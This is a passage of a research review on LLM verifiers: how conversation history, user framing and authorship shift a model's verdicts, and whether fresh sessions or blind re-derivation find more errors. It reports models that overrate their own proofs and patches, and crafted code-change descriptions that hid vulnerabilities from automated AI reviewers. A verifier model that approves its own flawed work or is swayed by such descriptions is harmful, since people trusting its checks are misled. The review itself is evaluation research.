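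Results on Ministral count against the simplest explanation, that models repeat their earlier verdicts. Most of the Qwen models' episodes ended with the verdict "correct", and a model might just write that word again. Mazaheri and Mazaheri therefore built episodes from faulty solutions, so that the model would report an error and repair it. Repetition should then raise false alarms, but on Ministral they fell by another 4.1 to 5.9 points, depending on the wording.

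The other two models are a weaker test of the explanation. For Qwen3.6-27B, the "repair" of the faulty solution still ended in the verdict "correct" in 37 of the 50 episodes, and the extra effect was absent. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the extra effect was clear with only one wording. The faulty solutions also differed from the sound ones in content and difficulty, which may have changed the model's predictions about the next solution.

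A second analysis of Ministral avoids part of that problem. The model was so strict that it had reported errors in 33 of the 50 correct solutions used for the ordinary episodes. After those 33 episodes, its false-alarm rate on the new solutions fell by 10.3 points, while it hardly changed after the episodes that ended in "correct". The verdicts were not randomly assigned, but the pattern is again evidence against the model simply repeating its earlier verdicts.

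No single part of the episode explains the effect in all three models. An audit followed only by a restatement of its conclusion reliably lowered false alarms in 12 of the 15 combinations, and replacing the restatement with a repair request lowered them further in 10. The content of a real repair contributed to the effect on the Qwen models but had no measurable effect on Ministral, where the episode's report of an error mattered most.

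The result also depends on how the researchers chose their models. They kept only those whose false-alarm rate responded to an explicit change in framing, reasoning that a measure that never changes cannot be used to detect an effect. This excluded two Gemma models. In one of them, the episode raised false alarms by 1.6 points, so a completed audit does not make every verifier more lenient.

### When leniency is an improvement

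Mazaheri and Mazaheri ran the same conditions on 929 solutions that contained errors, to see whether the models had also become better at telling sound solutions from faulty ones. On Ministral, the detection rate fell from 96.9% to 95.7% while the false-alarm rate fell from 69.1% to 62.6%. These rates give a d′ of 1.37 before and 1.40 after, so discrimination barely changed. The threshold, c, rose from −1.18 to −1.02, which means the model was still biased towards flagging solutions, but less than before.

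Across the study, the threshold moved towards leniency in all 15 combinations, and the shift was still significant in 13 of them after correction for multiple tests. No change in discrimination was significant after correction, but the estimated change was positive in 13 of the 15 combinations, and this design is less sensitive to changes in discrimination than to shifts in the threshold.

Whether the new threshold is better depends on what the verifier had been flagging. One of the researchers read 50 of Ministral's false alarms and judged 41 (82%) to be wrong. Eight were defensible on a stricter reading of the solution than the human annotators had used, and one pointed to a probable mistake by the annotators. In one of the 41, the model accepted that 5 trees times 6 lemons times 10 years makes 300, then objected to the logic of the units. A verifier that raises fewer objections like this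 has improved, even if it is no better at mathematics. The sample covers only one model, and no second person checked the labels.

The gain also depends on how common errors are and how much worse it is to miss one than to raise a false alarm. Suppose Ministral checks 100 solutions, 20 of them faulty. It would wrongly flag about 55 of the 80 sound solutions with no earlier conversation, and about 50 after an audit and repair. After the audit and repair, it would also miss 0.25 more faulty solutions on average. The stricter setting, with no earlier conversation, is therefore better only if a missed error is more than 20 times as bad as a false alarm. If half of the solutions were faulty, the threshold would be about five times, which may well be realistic for a flaw in a payment system.

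Reasoning alone removes much of the excess strictness. When the two Qwen models reasoned before their verdict, their false-alarm rates dropped to about 6%. The episode still lowered these rates by 1.3 and 1.1 points compared with the filler, a similar proportional drop to before, and again the threshold moved without any visible change in discrimination. But balanced accuracy no longer rose. The models now raised few false alarms, which left less for leniency to correct.

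### A long run of verdicts

In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) studied what happens when a model judges many items in one conversation, which is cheaper than opening a session for each. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for production, whether a forum comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy. Each item appeared either alone or after 5 to 50 earlier questions with answers. Those earlier answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split.

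Temkit's paper concludes that verdicts drift towards whichever answer dominated the history, and that "no" has a stronger effect than "yes". Mazaheri and Mazaheri cite this conclusion and present their results from faulty solutions as evidence against it. However, the numbers in Temkit's paper do not clearly support it. The paper defines its bias score as the change in the probability of the dominant answer, or of "no" when the history is balanced. After mostly "yes" histories, the score was +0.053, so "yes" became about 5 percentage points more likely. After mostly "no" histories, it was −0.113. By the paper's definition, this means that "no" became about 11 points less likely, although the text describes it as a shift towards "no". Balanced histories scored −0.101, which would mean that "no" became about 10 points less likely.

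For two of the models, GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B, Temkit also recorded the probability that an answer about code would start with "Yes". Without a history, this probability was 13% and 14%. It rose after both kinds of history, including those full of rejections. If the bias scores for these models and items meant a shift towards "no", the probability would have had to fall by 30 to 40 points, which is impossible from a starting point of 13% or 14%.

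If the definition is right, earlier verdicts of any kind made most of these models more willing to approve the next item, and a run of rejections had a larger effect than a run of approvals. That would agree with Mazaheri and Mazaheri, whose models became more lenient after an audit, with Ministral most lenient when the audit had found an error. The check covers only code review by two small models, so the direction of the effect remains uncertain for the other models and subjects until someone recomputes it from the raw answers.

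Conversation history changed a model's majority answer over ten runs, in either direction, in 15% of all the combinations tested and in 29% of those about code, though some of these changes must be chance. People most want a second opinion on borderline cases, and history affected these more. Items on which a model's answers were already divided moved about twice as much as those on which it always gave the same answer.

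Another experiment deserves less weight because its items were ordered from good to bad. As models judged them in sequence, the share of "no" answers rose from 7% to 100%. Temkit describes this as drift, but a perfect judge would have produced much the same increase.

### The user's framing

People who ask for a review usually add some context, such as who wrote the work, what worries them, or that another tool has already passed it. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured how such remarks affected eight models that had to decide whether a piece of code was vulnerable. The researchers kept the code the same and varied three kinds of context, each with a reassuring and an alarming version. They described the author as either a principal security engineer or a newly hired junior developer, framed the task as either a routine check that the code met security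 standards or a search for threats, and said that an earlier analysis had marked the code either safe or vulnerable.

All eight models responded to these cues. The paper's measure of the effect uses the differences in detection and false-alarm rates between the two versions. It averaged 33.2% for the framing of the task, 23.5% for the earlier verdict and 18.4% for the author. Most models flagged more code after an alarming cue and less after a reassuring one, but some did the reverse when the cue was the author or the earlier verdict.

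The cues did not make the models better at finding vulnerabilities. Detection and false alarms rose or fell together by nearly the same amount, so balanced accuracy stayed about the same. Models that changed their verdict from safe to vulnerable often could not name the flaw. Verdicts on flaws that require understanding what the code does were 1.3 to 2 times as sensitive to the cues as verdicts on flaws with a recognisable surface pattern. Shahriar and colleagues limited explanations to ten words, which may have prevented some reasoning that would have made the verdicts more stable.

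Misleading statements inside the code may have less influence. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that Thornton found no significant effect of adversarial comments on frontier models, though the benchmark had only 100 samples and could have missed a shift of several points. The paper also reports that Alexopoulos and colleagues hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from automated reviewers by carefully refining the descriptions of a code change, while cruder descriptions could backfire by raising suspicion. So a plain assurance that a change contains no bugs won't necessarily make a reviewer more lenient, and may make it stricter.

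The wording of a challenge also affects how often a model adopts a false answer. Dutta and colleagues compared a flat contradiction, which called the model's answer incorrect and supplied a false one, with 12 other ways of proposing the same false answer. Some were tentative, such as asking whether the answer might be something else, and others claimed expertise. On average, the three models adopted the false answer 13 to 29 points less often after these alternatives than after the flat contradiction. The size of the effect varied widely between phrasings, and each model had at most 37 suitable questions.

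Framing can carry over into a new session even when the model's earlier claims are left behind with the old transcript. Suppose someone copies in the analyst's original request so that the verifier knows what each row means. If the request says that the export "probably has duplicates", the verifier receives her expectation along with the facts. *Trusting the Tool* describes a further study, ALIBI, in which separating code from unverifiable comments worked better than telling the model to distrust the comments.

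### Length

The experiments above included several controls for the possibility that long conversations make models less careful, and length alone explained little. The filler exchange in Mazaheri and Mazaheri's study was as long as the audit and repair but did not lower false alarms in the same way. In the conversations that Huang and colleagues examined, the errors vanished when unrelated text of equal length replaced the earlier replies.

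Temkit found almost the same effect after 5 earlier verdicts as after 50. Five one-sided verdicts among 45 balanced ones had the same effect whether they came at the start of the conversation, at the end, or throughout. When 50 simple factual questions, such as one about the capital of France, replaced the balanced verdicts, the shift shrank from 0.30 to 0.05 for GPT-4.1 Nano and from 0.45 to 0.18 for Llama 3.2 3B, so some of Llama's shift had nothing to do with earlier evaluations. Llama's probability of beginning with "Yes" also kept rising between 5 and 50 turns, so the effect does not always level off early.

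Extra conversation can help if it comes after the error. In one of Dutta and colleagues' experiments, where the user had disagreed in a more ordinary tone, Llama recovered the right answer in 24 of 47 cases when asked immediately and in 33 when five neutral exchanges came first. In another experiment, which used different phrasings of the false claim, neutral exchanges made hardly any difference.

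All these conversations are short compared with those of an agent that has read files and run tools for several hours. Dutta and colleagues limited the context to 8,192 tokens, and a series of fifty brief verdicts is far shorter than the transcript of a day's programming. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether a verifier would still find the relevant line in a transcript a hundred times as long.

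### Is it confirmation bias?

People often say that a model that approves its own work has confirmation bias, the psychological term for a tendency to seek out and interpret evidence in ways that support what one already believes. If a verifier has this bias, experiments should show that it favors the particular claims it has made and doesn't just become more generous towards everything. It should favor its wrong claims as well as its right ones, which would make it worse at telling them apart. And if it earlier judged something faulty, it should become harsher towards it.

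The audit-repair results do not fit. The verifier had no earlier view of the solution it was judging, it did not get measurably worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and on Ministral an earlier finding of error made it more lenient. A shifted threshold is enough to describe these results and most of what Shahriar and colleagues found. In their study, the earlier verdict concerned the same code and most models moved towards it, but it came from outside the model and affected judgments of safe and vulnerable code about equally.

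Llama's behaviour in the experiments with false corrections looks more like defending a claim, since it often repeated the false answer after being told to disregard it. But Llama had first answered the same question correctly in two wordings, and gave that answer up when a user insisted. A bias towards existing beliefs should have protected the first answer, but Llama stuck to the most recent one. The t-SNE bug doesn't require any belief, because the model only had to copy a setting from nearby code.

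The best evidence for selective defence is still Khullar and colleagues' finding that models lost discrimination mainly when judging their own patches. A general shift towards leniency would have favoured other models' patches too. Their results for essays were mixed, however, which shows that the defence, if that is what it is, does not extend to everything labelled as the model's own.

A cleaner test would have the same verifier judge both its own patch and an unrelated one of similar quality in the same inherited conversation. A more lenient threshold should benefit both patches, while confirmation bias should mainly benefit the verifier's own patch.

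## Does a fresh session find more errors?

The experiments so far mostly measured how a verdict on one artifact changes with its position or its history. People who paste a finished document into a new session usually want a list of its mistakes, and a harsher rating doesn't guarantee a more complete list. Song (2026) tested this use directly in *Cross-Context Review*, counting how many known errors in documents and programs the same model found with and without the conversation that had produced the work.

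Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 artifacts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. In separate sessions, it then planted five errors in each, 150 in all. One error made a program that counted business days treat Saturdays as working days. Another, in a presentation script, credited MCP, a protocol that connects models to tools, to OpenAI instead of Anthropic. The same model did all 360 reviews, checking each artifact three times under each of four arrangements.

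| What the verifier has | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session: the artifact only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session: one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New session: the original request and the artifact | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session: a second review after the first | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

By these figures, the fresh session did not find more errors. It found 27.1% of the errors Claude had planted, while a single review in the same session found 28.3%. The fresh session's F1 was slightly higher because its precision was higher, meaning that a larger share of the errors it reported were planted ones. All four arrangements missed more than 70% of the planted errors.

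Comparing the second and third rows is fairer, since both verifiers have the original request. In that comparison, the fresh session's F1 was 3.3 points lower. Song thinks that any text connected with producing an artifact, even the request, anchors the verifier to the producer's view. The data are too noisy to confirm or refute this.

### The correction

The first version of the paper, from March 2026, claimed that the artifact-only session beat all three alternatives. The *p*-values, which give the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the arrangements were equal, were 0.008 against a single same-session review, 0.004 against the session with the request, and below 0.001 against the repeated review. The tests used only the first of the three runs.

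Song later audited the session records for his study of reviews by other models. In one same-session run, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. He could not confirm that they were unedited model output, so he excluded the run. It had the lowest score of the three same-session runs, so excluding it raised the average for a single same-session review from about 24.6% to 27.1%.

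The revised paper averages the remaining runs for each artifact and corrects for three comparisons. Only the fresh session's advantage over repeated same-session review remains significant, with an adjusted *p* of 0.004. The adjusted *p* is 0.057 for the comparison with the session that had the request and 0.26 for the comparison with a single same-session review. That last result depends heavily on excluding the suspect run. With the run included, *p* would have been 0.021 before correction.

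The scores for each run are more informative than the averages:

| F1 | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, artifact only | 37.2% | 25.0% | 23.7% |
| Same session, one review | 25.7% | 28.6% | (19.4%, excluded) |
| New session, request and artifact | 23.8% | 20.8% | 26.9% |
| Same session, second review | 18.7% | 22.5% | 23.9% |

The artifact-only session ranked first only in run 1. In run 2 it did worse than the single same-session review, and in run 3 it did worse than the session with the request and very slightly worse than the repeated review. The first version stated that the ranking was the same in all three runs.

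Even the surviving result depends almost entirely on run 1. The artifact-only session beat the repeated review by 18.5 points in that run and by 2.5 in the next, but trailed it by 0.2 in the last. The statistical test treats the 30 artifacts as independent evidence, which is reasonable unless something affected a whole run at once. In that case, all 30 artifacts would have shifted together and the *p*-value would be too small.

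The artifact-only score fell by 12 points between runs 1 and 2, and there is some reason to suspect that chance alone doesn't explain the fall. In a follow-up experiment with the same model and artifacts, discussed below, the F1 of a given artifact typically varied by about 9 points between runs, so an average over 30 artifacts should vary by only about 2 points through chance. This estimate is rough because the follow-up used a different scoring program, but the scores would have to be much noisier for a 12-point fall to be unremarkable.

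These results don't show that the two arrangements are equally good. Based on the first version's test, the difference in run 1 had a standard error of about 4 points, so the experiment could easily miss a real advantage of several points for either arrangement.

### What did the same-session verifier receive?

Song lists the context of the same-session reviews as "full history", but he ran every review in a Claude Code sub-agent, which starts with an empty context. The sub-agent could have seen the conversation only if its brief included it. The experiment's main script specified the review as a further turn after the generation conversation, but Song acknowledges that there is no record of the prompts these sessions actually received.

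The experiment may never have created the conditions that make a model lenient, which would limit what the comparison can reveal about self-attribution bias. If the transcript was pasted in, the model's earlier reply would have appeared inside a user turn, where Khullar and colleagues found hardly any leniency. Song's verifiers were also looking for errors planted afterwards in other sessions, rather than mistakes the model had just made. Because the specified review message includes the artifact, even a genuine next turn would have put the faulty version in the user's message.

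An unedited transcript might even have helped the verifier, because it would contain the artifact as Claude first wrote it. Comparing that with the altered version in the review message would expose every planted error. The 28% detection rate suggests that few verifiers, if any, had both versions to compare. It is still unclear whether there was a transcript at all and, if so, which version it contained.

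The conversations were probably short, because Claude wrote these artifacts from fixed prompts. There would have been little to inherit beyond a request and a reply. Song, however, motivates his method with production sessions of 50,000 tokens or more, compared with about 5,000 for a fresh review. A long working session, with abandoned approaches and repeated defenses of earlier decisions, may well have a different effect.

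### Language and scoring

In run 1, Claude wrote 20 of the 30 artifact-only reviews in English and most of the run's other reviews in Korean. Song originally argued that language could not explain the whole result, because the sessions that included the request had also produced English reviews and had scored worse. His later count contradicts his claim that those sessions produced English reviews.

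The English reviews may also mean that the prompts differed. In the follow-up, where Song used a Korean prompt throughout, 94% to 96% of the output was in Korean. The main script also specified Korean prompts for the original experiment, yet so many of the artifact-only reviews came back in English. The review template printed in *Cross-Context Review* is in English and includes an instruction to review "from a fresh perspective", which is not in the script's prompt. If the artifact-only sessions in run 1 received different instructions from the rest, the wording could explain their good results.

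It is unclear whether using English would raise or lower the scores. Claude may reason better in English, but the program that matched reported errors to planted ones compared keywords with descriptions in Korean, so it probably scored English reviews too low.

That program scored each report on its resemblance to a planted error and counted two or more points as a match, and nobody checked the matches by hand. Naming the exact line earned three points, so a reviewer could get credit for a wrong complaint about the right line. A report could also match by giving a line number within five lines of the error and the right error type, which earned one point each.

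The choice of matcher can affect scores by much more than the 1.5 points between the top two arrangements. For the follow-up paper, *More Rounds, More Noise*, Song (2026) wrote a matcher that handled Korean word endings better. With it, a single artifact-only review of the same 30 artifacts scored 37.6% instead of 28.6%. Song attributes the rise to the matcher and reports that rescoring the original data gave similar values. But the reviewers also produced 9.3 reports per artifact instead of 4.5. A matcher can't change the number of reports, so the two sets of reviews must have differed in some other way too.

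Most of the original experiment can't be checked further, because the records for all four arrangements contain no raw model output. Song calls them unverified rather than known to be clean. His papers are single-author preprints without peer review, and the tests cover one model reviewing material from one domain. Every artifact also contained errors, so nobody knows how many faults the four kinds of verifier would have reported in a clean document. (Song used fresh sessions to check the first paper itself, and one such review missed a number of invented authors in its references.)

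### Asking again

If one fresh review finds only a quarter or a half of the errors, the obvious next step is to ask for another. The original experiment included a second review within the same session, which scored worst of the four. Song took this as evidence that looking twice does not help, and that a fresh session must therefore do better because it lacks the conversation.

The instruction for the second review weakens that argument. As specified, it told the model that it might have missed something and to focus especially on parts it "did not point out before". A verifier that follows this instruction will leave out many of the errors it has already found. Song scored the second list separately from the first, so each omission counted as a miss. Only the comparison with this condition remained significant after the correction.

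A fairer comparison counts the errors that two reviews of each kind find together. In run 1, the first and second same-session reviews together found 53 of the 150 planted errors. Two artifact-only reviews together found between 45 and 64, depending on which two runs Song combined. Since 53 falls within that range, the comparison doesn't clearly favor either method.

The follow-up tested repeated review with all the reviewers in fresh sessions. After a first review of the artifact, a second reviewer received the artifact with the first reviewer's questions, with the questions and an author's answers, or with nothing else. The author was another new session of Claude that had only the artifact and the questions. Each arrangement had three runs except the last, which had one. The averages per artifact, out of five planted errors, were:

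| | Planted errors found | False reports | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 2.64 | 5.23 | 52.9% | 0.376 |
| Second review with questions | 2.96 | 9.17 | 59.1% | 0.293 |
| Second review with questions and answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 60.7% | 0.303 |
| Independent second review | 3.10 | 9.70 | 62.0% | 0.263 |

False reports rose by 62% with questions and answers, and recall rose by 8 percentage points, although Song summarises the result in a later paper as no improvement in recall. He concludes that one round of review is best.

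The totals for two reviews combine the reports from both. The second reviewer could add reports but not remove any, so the number of false reports could not fall, and the second round's own contribution is more useful than the totals. With questions and answers, the second round found 0.37 more planted errors per artifact and added 3.24 false reports. About one in ten of its new reports was justified, compared with about one in three in the first round. In half of the artifacts, it found no new real errors.

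Song attributes this to "false positive pressure", meaning that a reviewer asked for more errors after the easy ones are gone will invent some. That may be true of reviewers who know about the first round. But the independent second review produced the most false reports, even though its verifier didn't know about the first. Accumulation explains that better. Separate reviewers, like two people searching the same text, will find many of the same obvious mistakes, but each will also raise a few doubtful points of their own.

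The scoring also counts duplicates against precision, so when both reviewers found the same planted error, the second report lowered the score even though it was correct. This happened most in the independent arrangement. Without this penalty, F1 calculated from the averages would be about 0.41 for one review, 0.37 when a second review includes questions and answers, and 0.35 when the second review is independent. One review still scores highest, but the gaps are only slightly more than half as large. A maintainer who needs to find every serious bug might still prefer two reviews, despite nine false reports for each extra real one.

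Song also tried a stricter way of combining three independent reviews, keeping only the findings that at least two of them had made. This gave an F1 of 0.393, the highest in the study. The difference from the 0.376 for a single review is small, and he doesn't report a test of it. A majority vote like this raises the threshold for flagging something, whereas pooling every report lowers it.

Seeing the earlier discussion, even a single exchange, can also distract a fresh reviewer. In one pilot case, a second reviewer given the discussion made four new findings, three of which were criticisms of the author's answers instead of the artifact. Song rewrote the prompt to forbid this, but false reports in that setup fell only from 11.4 to 10.5 per artifact.

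In these experiments, the requests for errors were open-ended, so the model could always name one more. The hospital analyst who asks again whether the 312 duplicates are real wants a second yes-or-no verdict on one claim. The 62% rise doesn't indicate how often the verifier would get that verdict wrong.

### Proofs with unplanted errors

Mathematical proofs let researchers study errors that models made themselves, often subtle ones in a long argument. A fresh verifier should also be able to check a complete proof given only the proof and the problem. Several groups that build proof-writing systems have separated the verifier from the proposer, and some describe what happened when they did not.

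*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response tended to claim the proof was correct, even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. The paper gives no figures for how often this happened.

The researchers' separate verifier differed from the proposer in its training as well as its context. It received the problem, the proof and a marking scheme, and was trained specifically to verify proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs as 0 (fatally flawed), 0.5 (sound with minor errors or omissions) or 1 (complete), and training rewarded the verifier for matching their scores. It could have earned that reward by giving a bad proof a low score for invented reasons, so the researchers trained a second model to check whether the faults the verifier listed were real, and added that model's judgement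 to the reward.

A verifier trained this way should find more flaws than an untrained one, whether or not it reads the proof in a new session. To isolate the effect of context, the same model would have to assess the same proofs with the same marking scheme, once in the response that contains them and once in a new session. Shao and colleagues do not report such a comparison. Their proposer started as a copy of the verifier, so it began with some ability to assess proofs. It may have lost some of that ability when they then trained it to write proofs.

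They next tried to make the proposer honest without separating the two tasks. In the new training, each response contained a proof and a self-assessment, and the reward, for a correctly formatted response, was

reward = 0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-score) × (quality of the self-assessment)

The separate verifier scored the proof, and accuracy was one minus the difference between that score and the model's own. If a fatally flawed proof scores 0 and the model gives itself a 1, its accuracy is 0 and it gets no reward. If it gives itself a 0 and describes the flaws well, its reward is 0.24. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment gets a reward of 1.

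After this training, self-assessment in the same response became useful. The model made 32 attempts at each of 31 problems considered for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. DeepSeek's own verifier rated the attempts the model had scored highest as clearly better than average. The training had rewarded the model for agreeing with that verifier, so the result is less independent than it looks. It is still good evidence that a model can assess a proof in the response that contains it. Much of the original overconfidence may have come from training that had never rewarded honest self-assessment.

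Average proof quality also rose substantially over repeated attempts. The model received its previous proof and self-assessment, revised the proof and assessed it again, up to eight times in all. Song's second reviewers could not improve anything in this way because they only added to a list. DeepSeek's procedure also stopped when the model gave its proof full marks, so the model did not have to keep looking for new faults.

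For the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues used separate verification on a large scale. One trained model wrote many candidate proofs and assessed each one 64 times, and the search ended early if a proof passed all 64 assessments. Human experts graded the best proofs and judged that the system had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad. The same weights can therefore write proofs and check them effectively. But the system also relied on special training and a great deal of computation, and Shao and colleagues did not compare it with a run that used the same amount of computation but had the model assess each proof in the session that wrote it.

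*QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof-writing system that uses general coding agents with no special training for verification, which removes one of these confounds. The researchers observed that a single session that both wrote and checked a proof tended to accept its own flawed arguments. Their earliest attempts already used separate calls to the same model, but the verifier still often missed subtle flaws, which they attribute to reasoning tendencies the two runs shared. They give no numbers for either observation, so we can't tell how much the separate calls helped, only that they were not enough.

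The final version of QED gives the verifier the problem and the finished proof, without the proposer's reasoning or failed attempts. It also splits verification into stages, after a single verifier responsible for everything missed important faults. One stage checks that the proof addresses the exact problem, that it is complete and that its citations are real, and another checks the argument step by step. In one configuration, with GPT-5.5 as both proposer and verifier, the system accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and specialists in the relevant fields accepted all 17.

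That is an impressive record for a model checking its own work in a fresh context, but 17 proofs are too few to establish a very low error rate. Even if 16% of the proofs that the system accepts were wrong, there would be about a one in twenty chance that all 17 were correct. An and colleagues also don't report how many of the 197 rejected candidates were sound, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. Because the final design changed both the division of labour and the separation, its success can't be credited to the fresh context alone.

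Google DeepMind's Aletheia, the subject of *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026), divides the work in a similar way. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes it as a loop of a generator, a verifier and a reviser, built on an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, and credits it with solving 6 of 10 research problems whose solutions were unpublished at the time. That result reflects the whole loop, and a strong base model and repeated revision could account for much of it, so it is weak evidence of how much the separate verifier gains from not having written the proof.

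In an earlier experiment, most of the answers that a separate verifier passed were wrong. According to a company's summary, *What DeepMind's Aletheia Experiment Shows and Our Experience Creating Takase.com* (2026), DeepMind applied an older and substantially weaker model to 700 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The verifier passed 212 answers. Experts could grade 200 of them and found 137, or 68.5%, fundamentally flawed. Of the 63 that were technically correct, only 13 answered the problem as intended.

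The verifier may still have been fairly good at detecting errors. If the model gave one answer to each problem and nearly all of the 488 answers the verifier rejected were wrong, the verifier caught roughly 78% of the wrong answers. Most of the answers it passed were wrong because the model had given so few right ones.

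## Should the verifier see the proposed answer at all?

A new session removes the conversation, but the verifier still reads the proposed answer, and that alone can sway its verdict. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven models judge answers that three other, generally weaker models had given to test questions. The judges saw only the question and the answer, and reasoned step by step before deciding. On MMLU Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects, every judge overestimated the share of correct answers, by 11 to 22 percentage points.

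Judges' mistakes are only partly due to not knowing the right answer. Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 scored only around 60% when judging wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly themselves. For most judges, being able to answer a question was only weakly related to judging someone else's answer to it correctly.

A stricter design, blind re-derivation, hides the proposed answer from the verifier, which answers the question itself. A separate step then compares the two answers. In the hospital example, the new session would contain the table, the remark that each row is one visit, and the question of how many duplicate records there are, but not the proposed answer, 312. If *q* is the question and *b* is the verifier's own answer, the first step draws from P(*b* | *q*) and the second from P(*v* | *a*, *b*).

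When each question has one right answer and the comparison is exact, the verifier's error rates follow directly:

- false-alarm rate = the share of right findings for which the verifier's own answer is wrong
- detection rate = 1 − the share of wrong findings for which the verifier makes the same mistake

A verifier that doesn't see the proposed answer can't be swayed by it, but it raises a false alarm whenever it fails on a question the proposer got right. Suppose it fails on 20% of those questions and repeats 30% of the proposer's mistakes. If 20 of 100 proposed answers are wrong, it would flag 14 of the wrong answers and 16 of the right ones.

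### Chain-of-Verification

The best-known version of this design comes from Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*. One model performs all four steps:

1. It drafts an answer. When asked for politicians born in New York, ChatGPT named Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg, among others.
2. With the request and the draft in view, it plans questions that test the draft's claims, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
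3. It answers those questions. Clinton was born in Chicago, Trump in Queens and Bloomberg in Boston.
4. It revises the draft in light of the answers, which removes Clinton and Bloomberg from the list.

The four variants differ in what the model can see during the third step and in how it compares the answers with the draft.

| Variant | In view when the model answers a question | Comparison with the draft |
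|---|---|---|
| Joint | The draft, the questions and earlier answers | Left to the revision |
| Two-step | All the questions and earlier answers | Left to the revision |
| Factored | That question only | Left to the revision |
| Factor + revise | That question only | A separate prompt for each question |

In the last variant, the separate prompt contains the original claim, the question and the new answer, and the model labels the claim as consistent, partially consistent or inconsistent. The revision prompt in the biography task describes the new answers as coming "from another source", so the model isn't told that it is checking itself.

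The researchers used Llama 65B, an open model from Meta, and gave it a few worked examples of each task. The easier list tasks asked for people of a given profession born in a given city, and the harder ones asked for members of Wikipedia categories, such as Mexican animated horror films. Another test used short factual questions with several answers. The model also wrote biographies, which an automatic fact-checker scored by the share of facts it could support.

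| | Easier lists, precision | Harder lists, precision | Short questions, F1 | Biographies, facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verification | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 55.9% |
| Joint | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 60.8% |
| Two-step | 0.36 | 0.21 | – | – |
| Factored | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 63.7% |
| Factor + revise | – | – | – | 71.4% |

Hiding the draft helped in every comparison, but it was rarely the largest source of improvement. In the biographies, asking verification questions added 4.9 points, hiding the draft and separating the questions added 2.9, and the explicit comparison added 7.7. The explicit comparison kept more true facts and removed more false ones. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 7.5 supported and 4.2 unsupported facts per biography for the factored variant, and 8.8 and 3.5 once the explicit comparison is added.

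The list results are based on few names. Over all 56 easier questions, the drafts contained about 33 right names and 165 wrong ones. The joint variant left 23 right and 55 wrong, the two-step variant 21 and 38, and the factored variant 21 and 44. Hiding the draft removed another 11 to 17 wrong names and about two right ones. The two-step and factored results are too close to show whether putting the questions in separate prompts matters. All three variants lost about a third of the drafts' right names, which Dhuliawala and colleagues call a relatively small reduction.

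"Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models" also reports that only about 17% of the names in the drafts were right, while the model correctly answered about 70% of the questions about individual names. As in the snowballing experiments, the separate questions were easier than the original one, so the gap doesn't show how much hiding the draft helped.

### Four claims checked by hand

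In an invented example, a model writes that India became independent in August 1947, that its constitution came into force the same year, that B. R. Ambedkar wrote the constitution and that Hindi is the national language. The date of independence is right, but the constitution came into force in 1950. Ambedkar chaired the committee that drafted it, so calling him its author is a simplification. Hindi is an official language of the Indian union, but the constitution names no national language.

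| Claim | Question | Blind answer | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence came in August 1947 | When did India become independent? | 15 August 1947 | Consistent |
| The constitution came into force in 1947 | When did India's constitution come into force? | 26 January 1950 | Inconsistent |
| Ambedkar wrote the constitution | Who wrote India's constitution? | The Constituent Assembly, with Ambedkar chairing the drafting committee | Partially consistent |
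| Hindi is the national language | What is India's national language? | Hindi | Consistent |

The check catches the wrong date. The claim about Ambedkar needs some judgement, because a comparison that required the same name would reject it. The check misses the mistake about Hindi because both runs share a common misconception. The question makes this more likely by assuming that India has a national language. "What legal status does Hindi have in India?" would have been a better test.

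The planner has read the draft, so its questions can easily leak the answer. If it asks "Did the constitution come into force in 1947?", the verifier sees the claimed year even though the draft is hidden, and a verifier that tends to agree can just answer "yes". If the planner asks "When did the constitution come into force?", the verifier has to supply a year, and a guess is unlikely to match the draft by chance.

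The answer to one question can also influence the answer to a later one. In the two-step variant, the model has just written "15 August 1947" when it reaches the question about the constitution, so it may be more likely to answer 1947. The factored variant prevents this by putting each question in its own prompt.

On the harder lists, Dhuliawala and colleagues compared yes-or-no questions with open ones. In the factored variant, precision was 0.19 with yes-or-no questions and 0.22 with open ones. In the joint variant, where the draft is visible, it was 0.15 with both, as we would expect if the draft had already revealed the proposed answer. In their examples, ChatGPT correctly gave Fumio Kishida's birthday as July 29, 1957, then agreed when asked whether he was born on July 27. It also said yes when asked whether John F. Kennedy Jr. was born in Boston, but then named the hospital in Washington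 where he was born.

These examples suggest that models tend to agree with a leading question, but a larger experiment found a tendency to answer "no" in English. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five models on questions about legal texts in several wordings. The neutral wording might ask whether a clause was "valid" or "void", while a yes-or-no wording asked only whether it was valid. In English, all five models chose the negative answer more often with the yes-or-no wording. GPT-4o's share of negative answers rose from 37% to 63%. Four of the five models also said "no" more often when asked whether they disagreed, although "no" then meant agreement. There was no consistent pattern in German or Polish.

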